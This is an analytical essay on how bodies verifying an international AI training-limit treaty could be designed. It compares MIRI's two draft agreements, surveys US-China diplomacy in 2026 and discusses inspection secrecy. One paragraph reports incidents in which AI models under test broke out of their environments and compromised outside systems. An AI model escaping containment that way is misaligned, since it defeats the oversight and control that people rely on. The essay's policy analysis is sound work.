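# Designing the bodies that would verify an international AI agreement: small councils, full conferences and inspectorates

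## What would an AI agreement have to verify, and which bodies would do it?

Under an international agreement limiting AI development, states would accept limits on how they train AI models and let others check that they comply. No such treaty exists. Checks would be needed because the states whose signatures matter most are rivals, and none of them is likely to hold back on another's word alone. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, make verification central to their draft agreement. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs and restricts dangerous lines of research.

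Verification means checking whether each party (a state bound by the agreement) does what it promised. The large arms control treaties divide this work among three bodies, and an AI agreement would probably need similar ones. The plenary body, usually called a "conference" or "assembly", gives every party a seat and usually meets once a year. The executive body, usually called a "council" or "board", has fewer members and makes decisions between plenary meetings or in the plenary body's place. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors, led by a director-general. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, these bodies are the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the Secretariat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical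 Secretariat.

### One suspicious training run

Consider a hypothetical agreement that caps every training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. FLOP are floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, and are the usual unit for measuring a run's computation.

**Declaration.** A party notifies the secretariat that one of its companies will train a model at a named data centre, on 5,000 H100-equivalents, for 40 days. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.) The secretariat can estimate the size of the run from the number of chips (*N*), each chip's peak operations per second (*p*), the fraction of that peak the operator achieves (*u*), and the length of the run (*t*).

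$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume *u* is 40%. The declared run then comes to about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the cap, and the secretariat files the declaration without a vote.

**Monitoring.** The secretariat compares the declaration with evidence such as electricity meter readings, records of chip sales and perhaps data from sensors at the site. Parties also use their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote monitoring, which arms controllers call national technical means. Twelve days into the run, the data centre is drawing about 14 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, the declared chips should need about 7 megawatts.

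An **anomaly** is a finding that does not fit the party's declaration, but it does not establish a violation. If 10,000 chips are all training the declared model, the run will reach about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 40 and break the cap. But the extra 5,000 might be answering customers' questions with an existing model, which this imaginary agreement allows, and the electricity meter would show the same reading. The 5,000 declared chips could also break the cap on their own if they ran at 60% of peak performance rather than 40%, since they would then pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days. The secretariat therefore asks the party for an explanation. Ideally, most anomalies would end here, explained by a late form or a faulty meter.

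If the explanation is unconvincing, the secretariat could send inspectors on its own authority under a standing right of routine inspection. A challenge inspection, which another party requests at short notice because it suspects a violation, normally involves the executive body, either because its members must approve the visit or because they can stop it. If all 10,000 chips are training one model, they add about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reach the cap on day 29, some 17 days after the monitors noticed the power draw. An executive body that met four times a year would probably not learn about the breach until after it was complete.

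Once inside, the inspectors count chips, check serial numbers against the register and look for evidence of what the chips have been doing. The rules let the host shield unrelated secrets. The inspectors then report the facts they found, which might be that 10,000 chips were present and that the two halves of the site were exchanging data at a rate typical of joint training.

**Compliance finding.** The executive body then normally decides formally whether the party has broken the agreement, because the question is only partly technical. A company may have hidden the second half of the cluster from its own government, or an official may have misread the declaration form. The body's members have to judge whether the facts amount to a breach, and who committed it.

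If a party carries out a prohibited training run, the executive body can call on it to stop the run and delete the resulting model. The plenary body, where all the other parties have a say, usually decides on more serious measures, such as suspending a party's rights under the agreement. Governments impose the harshest penalties, such as trade sanctions or a halt to chip exports, because no secretariat runs a customs service.

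### What there is to check

Two of the four numbers in the estimate concern chips, so most of the work in the example was finding chips and determining what they were doing. Scher and colleagues would state the limits on training in FLOP and check them by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. A register can list 10,000 chips in a certain building, and a visitor can confirm that they are there. Verifying their use also requires checking whether their software is training a new model or running an old one, which can change within the hour.

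It is uncertain how well anyone could answer this question today. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that another state can check. They sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types, treat them as complementary, and report that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They think it will take more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries accept. A treaty concluded soon would therefore have to name its bodies before anyone knew exactly which tools they would use.

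FLOP are not the only possible unit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of *n* pieces, to which the model gave probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, it is

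$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations; a lower figure means a better predictor. Pachocki did not name a limit or a starting date. His measure is closer than FLOP to what people worry about, which is what a model can do, and inspectors could use it to catch a developer who found a way to train a strong model with little computation. It would also be much harder for inspectors to use. They can estimate FLOP from outside the building, at least roughly, but to measure perplexity they need to run the model on a text that its developer has not seen, and the model is what the developer most wants to keep secret.

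Older treaties are a better model for the bodies that would verify an AI agreement than for what those bodies would inspect. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal the material they account for, and they can swab for traces of uranium years later. A finished training run, however, leaves a file that its owner can copy to another country in an afternoon. The OPCW offers a somewhat closer parallel because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants whose equipment could also serve a banned purpose, but a chemical plant takes longer to convert than a cluster of chips.

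### Why inspectors do not impose penalties

In the imagined case, the people who counted the chips had no part in punishing anyone. Arms control treaties usually keep verification (establishing facts) separate from enforcement (imposing consequences). Under the IAEA's statute, for example, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Board itself can do little more than withdraw the agency's help. Economic or military sanctions are left to the Security Council.

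One reason to separate inspection from punishment is that a government that expects inspectors to decide penalties has every incentive to keep them out, or to treat each of their questions as an accusation. Also, if the staff who report a cluster's power draw choose the penalty, states that dislike the penalty will say the staff distorted the reading to justify it. The two jobs also require different skills. An engineer who can tell whether two halves of a cluster were exchanging data has no particular standing to decide whether a trade embargo is worth its cost.

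Dividing the work among separate bodies has drawbacks that may be serious for AI. Each handover takes time, which the party under suspicion can use to finish its training run. Everyone may also accept the facts without anyone acting on them. That risk is greatest in the most important cases, because the United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and either can veto a resolution against itself. A treaty that simply copied the IAEA's last step, referral to the Security Council, would have no working enforcement against the two countries that any AI agreement most needs to restrain.

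The compliance finding is hard to assign because it is partly technical and partly political. If the secretariat makes it, technical staff end up making a political judgement about a government. A council of states could make it instead, but its members may vote by alliance whatever the inspectors found. Much of the argument over the size, membership and voting rules of an executive body is about who should make this decision.

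### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI risks, warn one another of incidents and compare ways of testing models. None of their commitments allows inspectors from an international body or a rival state into a data centre.

The United States and China have gone furthest in dealing with each other directly. Their dialogue on AI dates from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but the United States at first issued no parallel statement. Both governments put it in writing in September, after Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits"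 and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House writes "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

Neither government has publicly explained in any detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor also asked who would be at each end. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel could still be worth having. If one country's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In the imagined case,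 the channel would help when one side asks the other to explain the anomaly, but it gives neither side a way to test the answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The main news afterwards was Bessent's statement that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's account of the talks did include a promise of greater cooperation on AI, as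 summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing, but when reporters asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

So at Shenzhen the United States and China added an oral understanding about military use of AI, but nothing about training runs. They had already addressed military use in November 2024 with an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed to build on. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a position that is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate.

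On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for a standing international body, after several incidents in which AI models under test had broken out of their test environments and compromised outside systems. The body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. These are tasks for a secretariat. The letter also calls for independent oversight of the models, but it binds no government, and the published proposal covers only standards and a registry, with no right of inspection. Not all experts agree on what caused the incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign and has blamed the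 incidents mainly on poor engineering.

France brought governments and companies together behind a declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories: nine states, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the means to shut a model down, even during training. They will support evaluation by independent outsiders "where appropriate". National authorities remain in charge of oversight. The signatories' only commitment on an international body is "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration is not binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that without regulators to follow it up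 "it will never work". The more serious gap for verification is that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted.

The newest commitments are domestic. At a meeting with Trump administration officials on 3 December, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. This account comes from a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an auditor might one day produce records that an international inspector could use, but the pledge gives other states no right to see them.

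The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported from a summit in Barbados that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to prepare for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. As of early December, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were due to meet in Miami in the middle of the month. Trump and Xi expected to meet there for the fourth time this year, and Reuters listed tariffs as their business.

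## How do the draft AI agreements divide power between a small council and all members?

Governments have not begun to negotiate a cap on training runs, but researchers have drafted the articles of two treaties that would impose one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

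The September and November drafts share much of their wording. Both would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Both would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the imagined agreement above, and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Both drafts also give the inspectorate the same seven divisions. They differ mainly in who governs. Under the September draft, all the parties and a council of fifteen would govern, while under the November draft the United States and China would.

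Both groups offer their draft articles as illustrations for governments to rework, not as negotiating documents. The September group writes that its members are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

### A conference, a council of fifteen and a secretariat

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the OPCW, with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Every party has one vote in the conference, which meets at least once a year. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget, elects members of the council and considers the compliance cases that the council reports. It can also adopt and revise the annexes, which would hold most of the technical detail, but only on the council's recommendation.

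The article on the agency's organs sets the conference's quorum at a majority of the parties but does not specify what majority the conference needs to make decisions. If the treaty had 193 parties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, 97 would make a quorum. If a simple majority of those present were enough, 49 states could then set policy for everyone. A two-thirds rule would raise that number to 65.

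Five of the council's fifteen seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). The conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with attention to geographic balance. Each member has one vote and no veto, and ten members make a quorum. Most decisions need a simple majority, which is eight votes when everyone attends and six when only ten do. Appointing or recalling the director-general, who heads the inspectorate, takes a two-thirds majority. The elected members hold two-thirds of the seats, so they could do either even if all five permanent members objected.

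The authors based the council's composition and voting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. They justify the five permanent seats by noting that the Security Council's permanent members were also the five original nuclear-weapon states under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They think the treaty would have failed without those states. For AI, the same argument applies to the United States and China, but it is much weaker for the other three permanent members, since MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft puts the United States and China well ahead of the rest of the world.

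The conference has broader powers, but the council makes most of the decisions that would affect a particular data centre. The council approves challenge inspections and decides whether a party has broken the treaty. If it finds a violation, it can require the party to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take their own action. On paper, eight governments could order the United States to give up its AI chips. The conference "considers" compliance matters, but the draft does not give it the power to confirm or overturn the council's finding.

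The full membership matters most when the treaty is amended. Any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. All parties must then accept it or, if the council has recommended it, 90 days must pass without any party objecting. Either way, one small state can block a change that every major power wants. The paper cites the NPT as a precedent for making amendments difficult, but the NPT rule it quotes requires a majority of the parties, which is far easier to reach than unanimity.

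### Two governments and a technical body

The November draft calls its parties a coalition and gives the coalition two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body that acts as a secretariat. The coalition has no standing conference. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints and can recall the director-general.

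All "proactive" council decisions require consensus, though the draft does not define "proactive". It separately gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either government can stop the staff alone, but both must agree to direct them. The consensus rule also protects a director-general whom only one of the two governments wants to remove, at least until the four-year term ends.

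In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council's members pay for the regular budget on a scale they set themselves, and the other parties neither contribute to the budget nor vote on it. Under the September draft, all parties contribute, on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses.

Parties outside the council can ask for a challenge inspection, raise a concern about another party's conduct, and recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. Each also sends a representative to the technical body's Research Controls division, which decides what counts as restricted research. This is probably their best source of influence, because the representatives take part in the division's work, though a council member can veto its decisions. The council must also convene a review conference every three years and invite all parties, but the draft gives the conference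 no power to change anything.

Between reviews, the council may hold deliberative sessions with parties it chooses. These parties can join the debate and receive the sensitive information they need to do so, but they cannot vote. The Netherlands would be an obvious choice, since MIRI's *Summary* notes that a single company, ASML, makes the machines used to manufacture most AI chips, and ASML is Dutch. If invited, the Netherlands could explain to the council how a new export rule would affect its industry, but it would have no right to attend.

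Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development may join the council. But changing the governance structure requires an amendment, and amendments take effect when the existing council members agree on them, so either the United States or China could keep a third country out. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two countries.

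The council must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but it does not need their consent. A party that strongly objects to a change can withdraw with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it must remove its larger chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The September draft has nearly the same exit clause, but it lets a party block the amendment first.

| Decision | September draft | November draft |
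|---|---|---|
| Setting overall policy | Conference (majority not stated), with recommendations from the council | Council, by consensus |
| Adopting the budget | Conference | Council, by consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Council, by two-thirds | Council, by consensus |
| Changing technical rules, including the training cap | Secretariat proposes, council approves by majority | Technical body decides, any council member can veto |
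| Exempting a type of training from the cap | Council, by two-thirds | Technical body decides, any council member can veto |
| Allowing a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Secretariat, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Finding a violation | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, with no objections | Council, by consensus |

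### Lowering the training cap

Either council would probably deal with changes to the technical rules more often than anything else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that rate continued, the treaty's cap on computation would also have to fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep the strongest permitted model from becoming more capable.

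$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would be about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four, close to the level at which supervision begins. Both drafts restrict the research that drives this trend, so the actual decline should be slower. Still, a fixed cap would become too high within a few years, and somebody would have to keep lowering it.

Under the September draft, the director-general proposes a lower cap to the council, whose members have 24 hours to find a consensus. If they fail, they vote, and a majority of the members present and voting decides. The United States and China could both vote against the new cap and have to live with it. Under the November draft, the technical body changes the cap, and the new figure stands unless one of the two vetoes it. The article on the council sets no deadline for a veto, so it is unclear when a company could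 rely on the new figure. (In both drafts the director-general can also make urgent changes for a limited time.)

The default matters as much as the size of the council. Under the November rule, officials in Washington who have no strong view of a proposal can let it pass by doing nothing, whereas a September council needs six or eight votes for every adjustment, even routine ones. But each November veto is absolute, and a government whose companies would suffer from a lower cap has a clear motive to use it.

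The September draft is also unclear about which body has final authority over some technical rules. The conference adopts and revises annexes, but the secretariat can change definitions with the council's approval. The definition of an AI chip falls under both rules, because it is meant to be made precise in an annex. If the council voted to count a new processor as an AI chip, a country that manufactured it could argue that only the conference had the right to decide, and the text would not settle the dispute. The draft is also inconsistent about exemptions from the cap. The article on training requires two-thirds of the council to approve them, but the article on voting requires a simple majority for everything except choosing or recalling the director-general.

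### The reasons given for a council of two

Scher and colleagues reason that an agreement would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed out, because most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. They add that a large state will join only if the agreement serves its interests. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly. Giving fewer governments a say over changes leaves fewer to persuade, and the technical body can act fast if only two governments can overrule it.

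The authors also think that states will give up as little control over their own security as they can, and that each of the two powers will want to judge the other for itself. They therefore centralise only a few functions, such as maintaining the limits on training and research, and give these to the technical body, under the council's oversight. They don't specify which other countries should eventually have seats, leaving that to negotiation.

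Their case for requiring consensus is less convincing. They write that it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus does protect against pressure in one country, but if both governments wanted a looser cap, perhaps because their companies were losing money, no other party could stop them. The September paper makes the same claim for its own amendment rule. The claim is stronger there because every party must accept an amendment. But this rule covers only the articles of the treaty, and a council majority could still raise the cap if the secretariat proposed it.

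Speed and legitimacy also conflict in the November design, because the United States and China cannot sustain a pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. The two countries therefore need nearly every state with chips to join. Scher and colleagues expect US and Chinese influence, along with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, to bring most of them in, with economic sanctions as a possible tool for holdouts. This may well work with small states, but a country that could build a serious AI industry of its own has more to lose by accepting limits that two foreign governments can rewrite.

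The November notes on the coalition's organs, MIRI's announcement of the agreement and its later *Summary* do not explain why the conference and the fifteen-member council disappeared. The September draft had already named an alternative to its own structure, in which only the United States and China would set up a narrow verification regime at first and then bring in other states. Its authors chose the broader structure to show what controls could look like if leaders around the world recognised the danger.

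In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Abecassis, a co-author of the November draft, treats the proposed agreement as a defensive military coalition and points to former rivals and enemies who formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat. Such coalitions do not usually give every member an equal vote on strategy. But wartime allies usually know who the enemy is, and many governments do not yet accept that superintelligence is a threat to them.

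### Two countries checking separately

The small council comes with a different kind of inspectorate. In the September draft, the agency is the main verifier and has a staff of diplomats and technical experts from the member countries. In the November draft, the technical body sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates, while the parties do much of the checking with their own officials and intelligence services. The United States and China each run a separate verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both.

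The two drafts differ on who approves a training run. Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the September draft, it reports the run to the agency and can begin training if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within 30 days. Under the November draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body could exempt some medical projects from this requirement. American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers and provide the auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, jobs that the September draft gives to the agency.

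Scher and colleagues defend the duplication as a safeguard. If the technical body missed something or one government influenced its staff, two other teams would be looking at the same evidence. They also believe that each power would accept only a verdict based on its own analysis, whether or not there was an international agency. That seems right. The duplication also makes requiring consensus on the council a little less alarming, since the United States could learn that China had cheated without China's agreement and would need that agreement only for a formal finding.

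The cited precedents are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow verified each other's compliance without a central agency. They are a good analogy for relations between the United States and China, but not for the case of the Brazilian company. The Cold War treaties gave each power rights over the other's missiles in exchange for access to its own. Brazil would admit inspectors from two foreign powers without gaining a matching right to approve their training runs.

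### Objections to the two structures

Both proposals discuss their own weaknesses. The September proposal concedes that a strong central agency requires a great deal of trust. Governments may find it politically impossible to give an international organisation so much authority, or may doubt its independence from its most powerful members. In that case, the proposal's fallback is to centralise only what has to be central and let states make their own arrangements for verification and enforcement, which is close to the November design.

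They also expect conflict between experts and politicians. Leaders may hesitate to let technical staff redefine what is legal, and the staff may doubt that diplomats can settle technical questions well or keep up with the field. Both drafts compromise by letting experts propose or make changes and letting governments block them. The September paper also mentions setting a separate procedure for changing each rule, based on how much the rule matters and how quickly technology might make it outdated. A small correction to the definition of a chip cluster might then need only the director-general's signature, while a change to the training cap might need a council vote. Neither draft works out these procedures, though they would reduce the routine work of a council of any size.

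Other proposals draw their expertise from different bodies. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. Haydn Belfield has proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments by concentrating AI infrastructure in monitored sites and tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might end up with unmatched economic and military power. Where the agreement expands a government's powers at home, they suggest narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards.

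This reply compares their agreement with having no agreement. Someone who accepts that comparison could still prefer the September structure, in which no two governments can set the rules for everyone else. "Multilateral controls" also sounds unconvincing when the governing council has two members. In its announcement, MIRI promised follow-up posts on the threat of authoritarianism and on how the proposal compares with other international arrangements.

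The most obvious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development. But MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. The November paper says governments are unlikely to adopt the whole agreement at once, and it also sketches a slower way to reach it.

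### Introducing the agreement in stages

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments start tracking chips and research and begin work on verification methods.

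In stage two, the two governments open secure channels between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, the hardware they run on, and the location and size of the data centres. These reports exclude model weights and algorithms. The two governments also notify each other before large training runs. Other countries can make voluntary disclosures in the same format.

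The binding commitments come in stage three. The United States and China lead negotiations on the training ban, chip monitoring and research restrictions, and test ways of verifying how chips are being used. Governments put the agreement into force, with its council and technical body, only in stage four. Stage five uses the time gained to work on the safety of superintelligence and its social and political effects, and stage six is the eventual safe introduction of superintelligence.

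The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles the first item of stage two, but the two governments have not promised annual disclosures or notice of training runs. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements have no mechanism for verification or enforcement. They are better described as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

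Moving to stage three would be much harder, because the two sides would need tests whose results both believed. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust, and they want public authorities and the AI industry to help find workable arrangements. A country that built the measuring device alone would have trouble persuading its rival that the device had no hidden functions.

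The order of the stages also affects governments other than the first two. They can take part in discussions from the beginning, and in stage three some of them make safety commitments and help pay for shared research. But the reporting formats and inspection procedures start out as bilateral and then become the framework for the wider agreement. A state that joins in stage four would find most of the procedures settled and would have no vote to reopen them.

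The September draft has no comparable sequence. It advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Its conference would exist as soon as the treaty took effect, and every party would have a vote.

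## What must stay confidential when a training run is inspected, and from whom?

Inspectors checking a training run have to see some of what its developer most wants to hide. Under the November draft, anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to let reviewers examine all the code and data beforehand, and supply copies of the partly trained model on request. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

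| What inspectors might see | What they would use it for | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Estimating the size of the run | Competitors copy years of engineering |
| Training data | Seeing what the model is learning to do | Medical, banking or classified records escape, along with trade secrets |
| Training methods | Checking that the developer uses only approved techniques | Others train stronger models on the same chips |
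| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Repeating part of the run or testing the model | Someone else finishes the training |
| Final model weights (the trained parameters) | Testing what the model can do | The whole capability spreads, including any dangerous part |
| Locations, numbers and wiring of chips | Counting chips and planning visits | An enemy has a list of targets |

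A leaked method could weaken the agreement itself, while leaked code or data would mainly hurt the company and the people whose records it holds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If an equally effective method leaked from an inspected site, a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

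Chip locations are a military secret as well as a commercial one. Under the November draft, each party would update a register of its large clusters every 90 days, including where they are and how they are connected. Another article lets parties sabotage, seize or attack AI hardware as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues even say that one advantage of gathering chips in declared buildings is that other states could disable them more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk under START I, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms in a classified agreement. But each also had missile submarines at sea that could not be located from a list, while a country whose chips are all in a dozen declared buildings has no comparable reserve.

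### Why inspections can be too revealing to accept

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The more the first state opens up, the more likely the second is to catch it cheating. Opening up also reveals information that would help the watcher in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

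$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection arrangement can satisfy both states. The minimum comes from the monitored state's temptation to cheat. Rearranging the paper's condition, and ignoring the discount on future gains, gives

$$\tau_{\min} = \frac{\lambda\,(G - S) - k}{(1-\lambda)\,S}$$

Here *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, *k* is the cost of trying, *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than facing punishment, and *S* is what both sides together save by having a deal. With made-up values of *G* = 60, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the watcher needs about a 16% chance of detecting cheating that has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period. If the chance of success is 10%, the watcher needs a 44% chance of detecting it. A training run can finish in weeks, so an AI agreement would probably need a relatively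 high chance of detection.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could open up until the other side was almost sure to notice any cheating. Opening up is unsafe because it can expose other secrets kept at the same site. They compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, work that could take place at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. Counting AI chips is more like inspecting the plants, while finding out what the chips are computing is more like searching the bases.

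The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show that the range of agreements both sides would accept can widen. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting missile sites anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home either. In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

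The sensor was only part of the explanation, because Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. They concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening it. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leadership or social unrest can lead a state that expects deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Better devices may therefore be necessary for an AI agreement but not sufficient.

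### Inspection and espionage in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

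Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would have revealed how Saddam was protected. His presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, although it had suspended the programmes by 1996.

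Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons, and avoided the 2003 war, if inspections had not threatened the regime. This explanation relies heavily on one cause, since Iraq had also hidden much of its biological programme for years and planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Other scholars doubt that inspections could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost, but that group worked after the invasion, in occupied Iraq.

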